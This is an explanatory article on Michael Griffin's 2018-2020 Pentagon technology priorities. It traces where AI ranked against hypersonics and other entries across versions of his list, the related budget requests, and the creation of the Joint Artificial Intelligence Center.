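# Michael Griffin's Pentagon technology priorities and where artificial intelligence ranked among them

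## The office, the 2018 defense strategy and the versions of the list

Michael Griffin was Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, from February 2018 to July 2020. He promoted a list of about ten "modernization priorities", technologies he thought the US military had to develop faster to stay ahead of China and Russia. Hypersonic weapons were his top priority. Artificial intelligence (AI) was on every published version of the list, usually in a single entry with machine learning, but its position ranged from first to ninth. Later research chiefs drew up their own lists. The one in force in 2026 has six entries, including AI and hypersonics, according to the Department of War's *War Department's Science Enterprise Maintains Tight Focus on Half Dozen Key Areas*.

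### A post with the power to persuade

Griffin is an engineer who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009. Before that he was president of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in new technology with CIA money. Around the end of the Cold War he was deputy for technology at the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the forerunner of the Missile Defense Agency. He wrote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Griffin* (2018) that he directed work there on interceptors, sensors and directed energy weapons. Several entries on the later list were therefore already familiar to him.

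Congress re-created Griffin's post in Section 901 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. The act split the office for acquisition, technology and logistics in two and gave research and engineering its own under secretary for the first time since 1986. Griffin told senators that the purpose was to let the new organization make its mistakes cheaply, on prototypes, before a system went into production.

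In his written answers, Griffin pointed out that Section 901 gave him no authority to direct the secretaries of the military departments, an authority that the new under secretary for acquisition and sustainment did have. At a hearing on April 17, 2018, eight weeks after he took office, a congressman asked him how his "broad and sweeping powers" were working. Griffin replied that they were powers "to offer advice" and "more the power to persuade", according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019). As an example, he said a four-star general had asked him why he could not simply have some money to buy drones, let his people break a few and work out how to counter a swarm. Griffin agreed completely, but neither of them had the power to provide the money.

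The next day he told senators that he could not direct funding or programs (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats*, 2020). He thought the services should run programs day to day. He wanted a role like that of a corporate vice president, who leaves a manager in charge of a program but can order a change of course. Some organizations did report to him, notably the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). But a public list of priorities was probably about the strongest tool he had for influencing how the Army, Navy and Air Force spent their money.

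### What the strategy contained

The 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS), the Defense Department's main strategy document, came out before Griffin took office in February 2018. Defense Secretary James Mattis announced it on January 19 (Garamone, *DoD Official*, 2018), one day after Griffin's confirmation hearing. In April, Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "I regret to say I did not offer a contribution to it," and added that the strategy should be "our bible".

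The full strategy is secret. The public version, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), deals with specific technologies in two main places. A sentence on the changing character of war lists eight groups of "new technologies": advanced computing, big data analytics, AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy, hypersonics and biotechnology. A few pages later comes a list of eight "key capabilities" for investment:

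- nuclear forces
- space and cyberspace
- networks for command, communications and intelligence
- missile defense
- the ability to strike inside an enemy's defenses
- forces and bases that can survive attack
- advanced autonomous systems
- logistics

AI falls under autonomous systems, with a promise to invest broadly in its military uses and apply commercial breakthroughs quickly. Neither list is numbered or has a stated order of importance. In the sentence on new technologies, AI comes third and hypersonics seventh.

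On April 13 Griffin told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the strategy called out "10 or a dozen" modernization priorities, which were now his to address (transcript, *Regaining the Strategic Advantage in an Age of Great Power Competition*). The public summary contains no such list of ten, but most of Griffin's list can be rebuilt from it. *Promoting DoD's Culture of Innovation* (Griffin 2018), his written statement for the April 17 hearing, divided ten efforts into five "mission-focused" and five "technology-focused" ones. The mission-focused efforts (networked command and control, space, missile defense, cybersecurity and nuclear modernization) correspond to the first four of the strategy's key capabilities. Hypersonics, directed energy and machine learning come from the strategy's sentence on new technologies. Quantum science and microelectronics are in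 neither place. Autonomy, robotics and biotechnology are all in the strategy but had no entries of their own in Griffin's list.

The list came after the strategy and mostly matched it, but someone also made choices about what to include. The strategy's secret text may account for the two extra entries, since Griffin, at Hudson Institute, named microelectronics among the priorities he attributed to the strategy. Mattis also influenced the choices. In August 2018 Griffin said that hypersonics and cyber were among the top priorities Mattis gave him when he took the job, according to Seapower (2018). Mattis had told Congress that spring that he wanted to "concentrate" research efforts that had become diffuse, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's New R&D Chief Has a Mandate for Change*.

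### The technologies

Thirteen technologies appeared on one version or another. Griffin explained some of them at length and others hardly at all.

- Hypersonic weapons are missiles that fly at five or more times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to the target. Griffin's worry, in brief, was that China's could threaten American aircraft carriers and the United States had nothing comparable.
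- Directed energy means weapons that do damage with lasers, microwaves or particle beams. Griffin wanted a 100-kilowatt laser on an Army vehicle within a few years, a laser of several hundred kilowatts on an Air Force tanker, and by the late 2020s a megawatt-class device in orbit to shoot at missiles. Drones were another reason. They are cheap, he said in AFCEA's *Communications Top Defense Technology Wish List*, and nobody can afford to answer them with Patriot missiles.
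- Fully networked command, control and communications (FNC3) means linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Griffin told AFCEA that nothing the military does works well without guaranteed communications, and that about 80 percent of the department's ran on commercial capabilities.
- Space covers satellites, their protection and the means to threaten an adversary's. Griffin's argument at Hudson Institute was geographical: the United States cannot cover the oceans with radars, so only sensors in orbit could spot a hypersonic weapon early enough.
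- Cyber covers both the defense of networks and attacks on other people's. Griffin wanted to be able to hold adversaries at risk in return for their intrusions. He also warned that AI, 5G and new satellites would each open further ways in.
- AI and machine learning (AI/ML) means software that performs tasks such as recognition and decision, often after learning from data. The uses Griffin mentioned most readily were targeting drone swarms and sifting surveillance data.
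- Autonomy means vehicles and weapons that act with little or no human control. Griffin's office listed it apart from AI/ML. The office's own case, which survives in MITRE's *USD(R&E) Top 10 Technology Focus Areas*, rested on persistence, speed and lower risk to human life.
- Missile defense means detecting and intercepting missiles in flight. Griffin thought the existing system good against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran, and not up to a mass attack.
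- Quantum science exploits the behavior of matter at the smallest scales for computing, encryption and measurement. Functional quantum computers were many years off "despite media hype", wrote Griffin (2019), in *FY2020 Science and Technology Posture Hearing*. Clocks, magnetometers and navigation sensors could arrive within a few years and would let forces find their way without GPS, so he put those first.
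- Microelectronics means computer chips. Griffin said that 80 percent came from Taiwan, "if I understand the figure correctly", and that Taiwan was uncomfortably close to China. He also feared malware in foreign chips, which could bring down the civilian economy even if the military's own chips were sound.
- Nuclear modernization means renewing the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines that carry nuclear weapons, along with the laboratories and command networks behind them.
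- Biotechnology puts cells and biological molecules to use. The office's description dwelt on detecting biological agents, on vaccines and on treatment.
- 5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks.

### AI's place in each version

The ten-item list that the trade publication Inside Defense reported in May 2018 comes from a memo by Griffin, which Inside Defense dates to April 20, 2018. Griffin asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to recommend objectives in each of ten "priority technology domains", and the board later printed the memo in its report (Defense Science Board, 2019). The memo lists AI/ML sixth and nuclear modernization tenth. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, keeps a copy of the Inside Defense list on which the tenth entry is autonomy, with an asterisk for a later update. The same MITRE page has two other lists, one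 from a DARPA call for proposals from small businesses and one from the website of Griffin's office.

| Date | Version | Entries | AI's place | Hypersonics' place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 17, 2018 | Griffin, written House statement | Two groups of 5 | 3rd of the 5 technologies; 8th of 10 if read straight through | 1st of the 5; 6th of 10 |
| April 20, 2018 | Defense Science Board, text of Griffin's memo | 10 | 6th | 1st |
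| February 2019 | Defense Science Board, the board's own chapters | 10 | 4th | 8th |
| March 1, 2019 | MITRE, copy of DARPA's call | 10 | 1st | 6th |
| March 28, 2019 | Griffin, sentence that opens the passage on priorities | 10 | 9th | 1st |
| March 28, 2019 | Griffin, detailed discussion in the same statement | 7 | 4th | 1st |
| Undated | MITRE, copy of the office's website | 10 | 1st | 9th |

The items on the list also changed, though the documents date the changes only roughly. Autonomy was on neither of the April 2018 lists but appeared on DARPA's list of March 1, 2019. That list omitted biotechnology, which was among the priorities in Griffin's statement four weeks later. Griffin had mentioned biotechnology in his April 2018 statement, but as general research, not as one of the ten priorities.

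Missile defense was off the list by March 1, 2019, though it remained among Griffin's concerns because the Missile Defense Agency was still part of his organization. Nuclear modernization stayed a little longer, as the last entry on DARPA's list, but was gone by March 28. At that date 5G was not yet a separate priority, and Griffin mentioned it only briefly, in the paragraph on cybersecurity. His office later added it as the eleventh entry.

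### How much the positions can bear

Griffin explicitly ranked hypersonics first, with directed energy close behind, but he ranked very little below those two. "There has to be a first, and hypersonics is my first," he said in March 2018, in his first public remarks in office (Defense News, *Hypersonics 'highest technical priority' for Pentagon R&D head*, 2018). In April he told the House Armed Services Committee that hypersonic strike was his "number one hot button" and that his concern about directed energy came "right behind". *New DOD R&D Chief Outlines Vision for Jumpstarting Military Innovation* (Ambrose, 2018) picked out the same two technologies from that month's testimony. Griffin did not give AI a number in any of these remarks.

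AI's rise from sixth or ninth to first on the website is not good evidence that it had been promoted, because the website's order is close to alphabetical. Only biotechnology and hypersonics are out of place, and "artificial intelligence" will head almost any alphabetical list of this kind. If the order did show priority, Griffin would have demoted hypersonics, his own favorite, to ninth, second from last. DARPA's list is alphabetical except for nuclear modernization at the end. The Defense Science Board's chapters start with cybersecurity and microelectronics because every other system depends on them, then cover emerging technologies, and then military capabilities such as hypersonics.

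The remaining versions begin with hypersonics and look more like a ranking. The April 2018 memo and the March 2019 sentence both put directed energy second, as Griffin said. The order after that is inconsistent. Command and communications fell from third to tenth, although AFCEA reported that Griffin put resilient communications at the top of his technology targets in an interview later in 2018. AI fell from sixth to ninth, but came fourth in the detailed discussion in the same 2019 statement. Griffin probably did not mean ninth place as a judgment, since he discussed AI ahead of cybersecurity, microelectronics and quantum science a page later.

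His statements before the list existed point the same way. At his confirmation hearing in January 2018 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Nominations*, 2018), he named eight areas that needed investment, with autonomous systems first, AI second and hypersonics fifth. In his written answers for the same hearing, he responded to a question about the highest-priority technologies with a list of near-term opportunities that began with hypersonics and did not include AI. Three months later, in his spoken opening statement to the House, he listed new technologies the department was researching, with AI near the front and hypersonics missing, but a few minutes later he called hypersonics his number one.

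## Why Griffin put hypersonics first and how he described AI

Griffin announced the ranking and explained why hypersonics came first in a speech at a defense conference in Washington on March 6, 2018. He said an adversary with hypersonic weapons could keep American aircraft carriers at bay. The United States would then have to "go nuclear" or let the adversary "have their way", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Griffin Says Hypersonics, Acquisition Reform are Top Priorities*. He apologized to people who championed other technologies and said he did not disagree with them, according to DSIAC's *Hypersonics Development a Pentagon Top Technical Priority* (2018). He made most of his argument for the ranking a month later, at the Hudson Institute on April 13 and before the House Armed Services Committee on April 17.

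### The case for hypersonics

Hypersonic weapons exploit a gap between air defenses, which deal with aircraft and cruise missiles at lower altitudes, and missile defenses, which mostly deal with warheads that arc through space or fall steeply out of it. They cruise in the upper atmosphere, at 80,000 to 200,000 feet according to *Defense Officials Outline Hypersonics Development Strategy* (Vergun, 2021). Griffin told the Hudson Institute that China had spent a decade developing a system that could cruise at these altitudes for several thousand kilometers.

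A ship would also detect such a weapon late. Griffin told the House that American defenses would not detect one beyond "several hundred kilometers". This is mostly because of the Earth's curvature. A radar at sea level can detect an object at 80,000 feet from about 560 kilometers away, and an object at 200,000 feet from about 880 kilometers. A ballistic missile that climbs to 600 kilometers comes into view at roughly 2,700 kilometers.

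A weapon flying at Mach 5 at high altitude covers about 1.5 kilometers per second. As a rough illustration, a ship that detects it 500 kilometers away has about 5.5 minutes before it arrives. If the ship is warned when the weapon is 3,000 kilometers away, it has about 33 minutes. Doubling the weapon's speed halves both times. Before the weapon arrives, the crew must identify it, decide to fire and get an interceptor out to meet it, possibly against several attackers at once.

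Griffin did not think shooting down a hypersonic weapon was the hard part, provided that defenders saw it in time. He used to teach missile guidance, and he told the Hudson Institute that a hypersonic vehicle is fairly fragile during its long cruise. It is easy to destabilize, cannot use decoys, glows brightly in the infrared and maneuvers less easily than an interceptor. But in its final dive, which might start 100,000 feet above a carrier group, he said it can turn so sharply that the defenders are "probably dead meat".

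Since Pearl Harbor, Griffin said, the United States has projected power at sea mainly with carrier groups and submarines. A Chinese missile with a conventional warhead is a tactical weapon, but if it can hit carriers and forward bases, it threatens the main American means of acting short of nuclear war. Griffin argued that this would leave the United States to choose between accepting aggression and using nuclear weapons.

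To keep any president from facing that choice, Griffin wanted American weapons "similar to but better than" China's and sensors that could spot an attack early. He argued that matching China was not enough, because when two sides are nearly level, a small gain may tempt one of them to attack while it still has the advantage. He wanted the new weapons soon, first on land and at sea and later on aircraft. After a successful Navy flight test, he asked why the next one should take 18 months or more instead of happening that August. He also complained to the Senate Armed Services Committee that DARPA had basically one wind tunnel it could use for hypersonic research.

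The sensors would be in low orbits. Griffin explained why in August 2019, when Heinrichs (2019), in *Ensuring U.S. Technological Superiority*, interviewed him again. He said hypersonic weapons are 10 to 20 times dimmer than strategic missiles, so a few satellites in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometers up, cannot detect them well enough. Light weakens with the square of distance, so a sensor 1,000 kilometers above the weapon receives about 1,300 times as much of its light as one in geostationary orbit. But a satellite that low covers only a small part of the Earth and soon moves past it, so continuous coverage requires a large number of satellites.

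### How well the case holds up

Some of Griffin's evidence was imprecise, which leaves it unclear how far behind China the United States was. He said in the March speech that China had carried out 20 times as many hypersonic tests as the United States. The magazine's report of the speech gives the period as a decade, while *The Great Hypersonic Race*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives it as five years. He described China's missile to the House as "a pretty mature system". A day later he told the Senate that China had fielded such weapons, or could, or was "close to fielding" them. Neither problem defeats his argument, because the United States would have needed a response even to a missile that was a few years off.

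In *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Cameron Tracy and David Wright (2020) simulated weapons that are launched by a rocket and then glide to their target. They found that over intercontinental distances, air resistance makes a glider slower than a ballistic missile on a low trajectory. They also found that satellites already in orbit could detect the glider for most of its flight. They called the weapons evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

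This weakens Griffin's argument less than it might seem. He was worried about ships and bases a few thousand kilometers from China, and only partly because of the weapon's speed. A ship's own radar would still give only a few minutes' warning of a glider that takes longer to arrive but stays below the radar horizon. Satellites can also detect a hot object more easily than they can track it accurately enough to guide an interceptor, and Griffin said the United States lacked accurate tracking. The study does count against his blunter statements that nobody would see the weapons coming, because even an imprecise satellite warning would give a carrier group time to alert its crews and change course.

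The case for matching weapons is weaker than the case for sensors. In *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, the Congressional Budget Office (2023) estimated that hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with maneuverable warheads. They would not necessarily be more likely to reach their targets unless the enemy had highly effective long-range defenses against ballistic missiles. Supporters of hypersonics can point to that exception, since China or Russia might build such defenses.

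They can also say that in 2018 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia ruled out part of the cheaper option, because it barred the United States from having land-based ballistic missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. When a congresswoman asked about the treaty, Griffin said that it did not hinder research, but that he was "not quite sure" why the United States kept to rules that its adversaries had abandoned. (China had never been a party to the treaty.) The United States withdrew in August 2019, so the treaty no longer rules out those missiles.

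The choice Griffin described between giving in and nuclear war also looks too stark. His own account of American power includes submarines, which are much harder to find than carriers, and the United States has long-range bombers and cruise missiles too. Losing several carriers would be a disaster, but the United States could still respond without nuclear weapons.

By August 2019 Griffin had loosened the ranking. He told Heinrichs that hypersonics had made "an awful lot of progress" toward the front of the nation's priorities, and that he had since moved up other things that were "maybe less flashy but even more important", naming microelectronics, 5G and space. First place therefore no longer meant most important, if it ever had, and probably meant something closer to most urgent and most neglected. The United States had done much of the early research on hypersonic flight and then deliberately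 not made weapons from it. "The enemy gets a vote," Griffin said in Kreisher (2018), *Hypersonic Technology Becomes a Top Pentagon Priority*, and the enemy had chosen to build them.

### What Griffin expected of AI

Griffin was more tentative about AI. On April 9, 2018, he told a conference on the future of war at New America, a Washington think tank, that in AI "we have an infant", not a mature adult. He said AI might have "some real advantages" and that the United States could not leave them to others (Broadway, 2018, *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare*). He described AI as a discipline to add to the existing dimensions of national security without losing any of them.

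Griffin did not think the United States was ahead in AI. He said there might be an AI arms race, but "we're not yet in it". The trade publication C4ISRNET also quotes him as saying that America's adversaries understood the possible uses of machine learning very well and that it was time "we did as well". He thought China already had a hypersonic weapon that could change the outcome of a crisis, whereas in AI he thought rivals better understood a technology that was still unproven.

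Griffin described defense against drone swarms more fully than any other use of AI. A small swarm had attacked a Russian air base in Syria that January. He told the conference that people could deal with a few drones, but asked whether they could deal with 103, or 1,000, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organization. At the Hudson Institute, he said a defender needs enough weapons and a way to find the drones and decide which to shoot at. He thought directed energy weapons were very close to being good enough, and that finding and choosing targets was the harder part. He said the crew of a Second World War bomber could probably handle six attacking fighters but not 106, and he hoped an AI system could handle that many.

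He compared this to the traveling salesman problem, the puzzle of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. It is hard because there are so many possible orders, about 3.6 million for ten targets and 2.4 billion billion for 20. Griffin said one could prove that no optimal solution was available, which is not quite right. A best order always exists, but nobody knows a method that finds it quickly in every case. His practical point still holds, because fast methods often give good answers and a defender only needs a good one. He wanted a system that would weigh how near each drone was, how fast it was flying and how important its apparent target was, but he said that goal had not yet been reached.

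Driverless supply trucks were his other main example, and he told the Senate that they might be "an early win". A truck in a war zone does not have to avoid pedestrians or follow road signs, so a fairly simple system might do. He expected the Army to have self-driving vehicles in the field before self-driving cars were on the streets. The trucks would save lives, because soldiers "basically delivering the mail", meaning food, fuel and other supplies, had accounted for 52 percent of casualties in theater.

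The 52 percent figure is less certain than its precision suggests. Griffin said he had heard Mattis use the example and was putting numbers on it. He did not give a source, name the war or the years, or say whether he was counting accidents. The U.S. Army's *Autonomous transportation* repeats the figure but credits it to Griffin, so it does not independently confirm it. Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* (2019) puts the share at "more than half". The Army article adds that collisions and human error are also significant risks in supply work, so driverless trucks could save lives even if enemy attacks accounted for a much smaller share.

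A year later, in April 2019, the Army demonstrated its first 10 driverless convoy trucks at Fort Bliss in Texas, according to Axios. Two drivers would still ride in the lead truck, and about half a dozen empty trucks would follow it. As Griffin had suggested, following a lead truck is easier for software than driving alone.

Griffin's best-known caution about AI came in the same Senate exchange, just before he mentioned the trucks. Senator Gary Peters had said that being first in AI might be "everything, in a lot of ways". Griffin answered that he did not want to become "overly occupied with the new shiny object", and immediately added, "I think AI is critical." A moment earlier he had said that if there was going to be a leader in the field, it had to be the United States. He seems to have been warning against excitement, then offering the trucks as an example of something modest and useful.

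By March 2019, Griffin was more specific about AI's weaknesses. He wrote in *Statement of Michael D Griffin* (Griffin, 2019) that DARPA's research would be critical to making AI "less brittle", more accurate and a more reliable partner for human operators. A brittle system works well in situations like those it was trained on but fails in unfamiliar ones, which is a serious fault in war.

He also opposed broad restrictions on AI exports, drawing on his experience in aerospace. Export controls had worked there in the short term, he wrote, but in the long term other countries had developed their own products and sold them around the world. American companies, meanwhile, had gone without competition that would have kept them sharp. He feared that the government was about to repeat the mistake with microelectronics and AI. "We should not wall off artificial intelligence," he wrote, "but we may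 want to protect certain data sets," though he did not specify which ones.

### The disagreement with Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt, who testified beside Griffin at the House hearing on April 17, 2018, gave AI the same rank that Griffin gave hypersonics. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. He said that hypersonics was Griffin's "first of a number of firsts" and that AI was his own "first among a number of firsts".

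Schmidt's reasons were long-term. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. AI would be useful for defense and perhaps for offense, and it needed preparation that the Pentagon had not made. The department had a great deal of data for training AI systems, but had failed to store much of it or had put it where nobody could use it. Most of its contractors could not yet do AI work. Schmidt also thought that the military designed weapons in the wrong order, and that it should get the software right first and then work out what airplane to build around it.

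Griffin put hypersonics first because of China's long-range conventional missile, which he considered "the most significant advance by our adversaries". When a congresswoman asked both men how the United States could keep up with China in AI, Griffin talked mostly about administration, specifically the AI center the Pentagon was planning and the need to bring some focus to its many projects. Another member asked about Russian work on military robots, and Griffin said he did not know about it and was "only cursorily familiar" even with American work.

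Each man had ranked the field he knew best first, but there is a better argument for Griffin's order than the one he gave at the hearing. Companies were already spending heavily on AI for their own purposes, and Griffin told the House that the Pentagon should adopt their advances and spend its own money on defense problems. Hypersonic missiles have no comparable civilian market. In written answers after the hearing, he noted that software's share of venture capital investment had risen from 55 percent in 2006 to 92 percent in 2017. Hardware takes 8 to 12 years to develop, which is too long for many investors. Although Griffin did not draw this conclusion himself, the government has more reason to rank a technology first if it is the only likely buyer.

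Schmidt's written answers partly support it. He too was concerned that technologies other than software were short of money, such as supercomputing, batteries, microelectronics and drone swarms. The two men disagreed less than their different top priorities suggest. Both thought swarms were a good problem for AI, and they agreed almost completely about the Pentagon's slow purchasing.

### The risks he raised

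Griffin mostly talked about the risk that the United States would fall behind and that adversaries might use AI to surprise it. He also worried that AI systems might prove unreliable or open new routes for cyberattacks. In his April 2018 appearances at the Hudson Institute and before the two committees, and in his March 2019 statement, he did not discuss whether a machine should decide to kill, whether AI weapons might harm civilians, or whether they might start a war by accident.

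In the week of the New America conference, representatives of 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss a possible ban on lethal AI weapons. The Center for Public Integrity reported that thousands of Google employees had just protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. A congresswoman brought up Maven at the House hearing, but she put the question to Schmidt, who said he had been deliberately kept out of the details.

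Griffin did not bring up human control, though it matters for his favorite use for AI, which was choosing targets among hundreds of drones. If people are too slow to make those choices, they will also have little time to check a machine's. He may have seen no need to discuss this because the targets in his example were unmanned.

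## What the priorities changed in budgets and organization

In April 2018, Griffin told the Hudson Institute that the Pentagon's internal five-year spending plan had "exactly zero dollars" for any of the new priorities. He said this was unavoidable because the National Defense Strategy was only three months old. The department had already largely prepared its fiscal year (FY) 2019 request, which he could change only at the margins. He said his real task was to reshape the FY2020 request, which would go to Congress early in 2019.

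Taken literally, the remark about zero dollars was wrong. Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee five days later that DARPA had done some of the most significant hypersonics work in the country. The Navy's flight test and Project Maven had also needed money. In March 2019 Griffin wrote that the department was "nearly doubling" its five-year investment in hypersonics, from $6 billion to $11.2 billion, so the earlier plan had included $6 billion. He probably meant that the new strategy had not yet led anyone to add money, which was bound to be true so soon after its release. But work on both hypersonics and AI was under way before he arrived, and he was trying to expand it and speed it up.

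The five-year figures are hard to reconcile with the annual ones. The $6 billion plan averages $1.2 billion a year, but Congress provided about $2.4 billion for hypersonics in FY2019 alone, according to Defense One's *2020 Budget Request Reveals Slow Shift Toward Great Power War* (2019). The larger plan averages $2.24 billion a year, less than the department requested for its first year. Either the department meant to spend the most at the start, or the five-year totals left out programs that the annual totals included. The near-doubling shows a change of direction, but the exact sums are doubtful.

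### The requests for FY2020 and FY2021

The Department of Defense announced its FY2020 budget request in March 2019 and its FY2021 request in February 2020. Both announcements highlighted four areas of new technology and gave the total requested for each. The amounts below come from those announcements, *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Proposal* (2019) and *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Proposal* (2020).

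| Technology | FY2020 request | FY2021 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonics | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion | up 23% |
| Autonomy | $3.7 billion | $1.7 billion | down 54% |
| Microelectronics and 5G | not among the four | $1.5 billion | – |
| AI/ML | $927 million | $841 million | down 9% |
| Directed energy | $235 million | not among the four | – |

The hypersonics request was 2.8 times the AI request in FY2020 and 3.8 times in FY2021. C4ISRNET mistakenly reported that the $841 million for AI was an 8 percent increase. In the transcript of the budget briefing (Department of Defense, 2020), acting comptroller Elaine McCusker mentions an increase of nearly 8 percent only for DARPA's AI efforts, which could grow while the total for AI shrank.

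The rest of the order does not match the one in Griffin's speeches. Directed energy, his second priority, had the smallest of the four amounts in FY2020, about one-eleventh of the hypersonics request. It was not among the four areas the next year, though work on it continued. *FY21 Budget Request* (Thomas, 2020) reports that the department asked to raise funding for its Laser Scaling Program, which was working toward a 300-kilowatt laser by 2022, from $81 million to $105 million.

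Spending is an imperfect measure of priority. Missiles are expensive to build and each flight test uses one up, while rerunning an algorithm costs little more than the computing. The department would therefore spend more on hypersonics than on AI even if it valued them equally. All four areas together came to about $7.5 billion in FY2020, roughly 1 percent of the department's $718.3 billion request.

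### Why the figures are rough

The largest change in the table, the halving of the autonomy figure, probably reflects a change of definition more than a cut. The FY2020 heading was "Unmanned / Autonomous", which Defense One thought could cover everything from drones that fly alongside fighters to robot submarines. The FY2021 heading was just "Autonomy". C4ISRNET warned that the new categories were hard to compare with earlier years because it was unclear which programs they included. The department was still interested in unmanned vehicles, as its request for two large unmanned ships rose slightly, from $447 million to $464 million.

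AI's rank in the FY2020 budget depends heavily on whether a self-steering drone counts as AI. The strategy groups AI with autonomy, and if their requests are added together, they come to 1.8 times the hypersonics request in FY2020 but only 0.8 times in FY2021.

Even the narrower AI figure of $927 million is uncertain. It included about $200 million for "Joint Artificial Intelligence", which covered the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) among other things, and $221 million for the follow-on to Project Maven. The true total was probably higher, because other AI work was probably inside programs with different names, such as aircraft or intelligence systems. When Congress passed the FY2021 appropriations, it complained of poor coordination and told the JAIC to inventory all the department's AI activities, with the funding for each, according to *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Thomas,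 2021).

Congress did not always appropriate what the department requested, and it was generous to hypersonics. Griffin put FY2020 hypersonics spending at $2.7 billion, slightly more than the request, and for FY2021 Congress met or exceeded the requests for the main hypersonic weapons and defenses. It raised funding for the Army's long-range hypersonic weapon from $404 million to $861 million, exceeding the $801 million request. It also provided $90 million for a new office to coordinate hypersonics work across the services, and $430 million of the $449 million requested for the main 5G program. Congress appropriates money program by program, so there is no single enacted figure for AI to compare with the $841 million requested.

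### The dispute over early-stage research

Some lawmakers thought the department was funding near-term weapons at the expense of research. For FY2021 the department requested about $14 billion for its science and technology accounts, which cover basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. That was 13 percent less than Congress had provided the year before.

At a hearing on March 11, 2020, James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee holding it, said that growth in this research was "almost always sacrificed to field the mature technologies of today". He asked how that could happen when Congress had created an under secretary "for the very purpose of looking past the horizon", according to the transcript, *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (House Armed Services Committee, 2021).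 Elise Stefanik, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that cuts risked skipping a generation of American scientists and engineers in fields such as AI and aerospace.

Griffin replied that the department had not abandoned research. He said its total budget was not growing and there were no bad programs to cut, so it had to choose between good ones. He had argued for more research money himself. The Army's science and technology request had grown by 6 percent and the Navy's by 1 percent, while the Air Force's had kept pace with inflation. The 4 percent cut was to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which included Griffin's own organization.

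William Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, conceded that "the innovation voices did not win" when the department closed its budget. He said that taking risks with basic research was eroding the foundation for later technologies, but added that the Air Force had put more money into classified research, which the public totals did not include.

The two sides were partly using different baselines. The FY2021 request was almost the same as the FY2020 request of $14.1 billion, but 13 percent below what Congress had provided for FY2020 after adding nearly $2 billion. Similarly, *FY20 Budget Request* (Behrens, 2019) reported that the FY2020 request was 3 percent above the FY2019 request but 12 percent below FY2019 funding. The department may have asked for less because it expected Congress to restore the money. Congress did so again, raising the accounts by 5 percent to $16.9 billion.

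Langevin still had a point by the department's own standard. Its planning guidance had historically called for research funding at least to keep pace with inflation, and he calculated that the flat request was half a billion dollars short. It is harder to show that hypersonics took the money. The hypersonics request rose by about $600 million, a similar amount, but Roper named nuclear modernization, the new Space Force and a network to link the services' forces as other competitors for funding.

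### An assistant director for each priority

Griffin organized his office around his list of priorities. Each had an assistant director, whom he described in his March 2019 statement as a "portfolio manager" for the whole department. These officials advised on budgets and looked for gaps and duplicated work. Most worked under one of two directors, one responsible for research and the other for prototypes of more mature technologies. The exception was the assistant director for AI/ML, who reported directly to Griffin and his deputy. Griffin attributed this to the field's importance and the number of disciplines it involved.

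By this measure AI ranked above hypersonics, but direct access to Griffin was less useful than it sounds because he could not give the services orders. The arrangement may have had more to do with how scattered AI work was than with its priority. Griffin had told the House in April 2018 that the department was said to have 592 AI-related projects, a number he could not verify. A hypersonic missile is a distinct program with a manager and a test schedule, while AI was a small part of many different programs and had to be located within them before anyone could coordinate the work.

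### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Schmidt's Defense Innovation Board recommended a central AI office in October 2016, before Griffin was appointed, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Mattis confirmed on April 12, 2018, that the Pentagon would create one. The next day Griffin said his organization was studying how to set the center up, where to put it, who should lead it and who should take part. He expected it to include parts of the intelligence agencies. On April 17 he told the House that he believed the center "comes under my area". The following day he told senators that some, but not all, of the 592 projects belonged in the center. Its first job would be to solve specific problems for the services, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Building an AI Product Factory* (2018).

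On June 27, 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, rather than under Griffin. Deasy had been at the Pentagon for only a few weeks. The memo gave him 30 days to propose a first set of large projects and 90 days to start them, beginning with Project Maven. The services had to coordinate with him on any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) pointed out that Griffin would "continue to promote" new AI technologies but had no specified role in the center.

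Patrick Shanahan gave no reason in his memo for choosing Deasy, but two are plausible. Deasy was also in charge of the department's large cloud computing contract, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018), and AI systems need computing power and well-organized data. The center was also supposed to spread shared tools and standards through the department, which is closer to a chief information officer's usual work than to research. Tadjdeh's *Joint AI Center Linking Services, Industry* reported that the center's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, later complained of "too many research-and-engineering efforts" that never reached operational use. His complaint is a good argument for keeping the center separate from a research office, but it isn't evidence of Patrick Shanahan's reasoning in June 2018.

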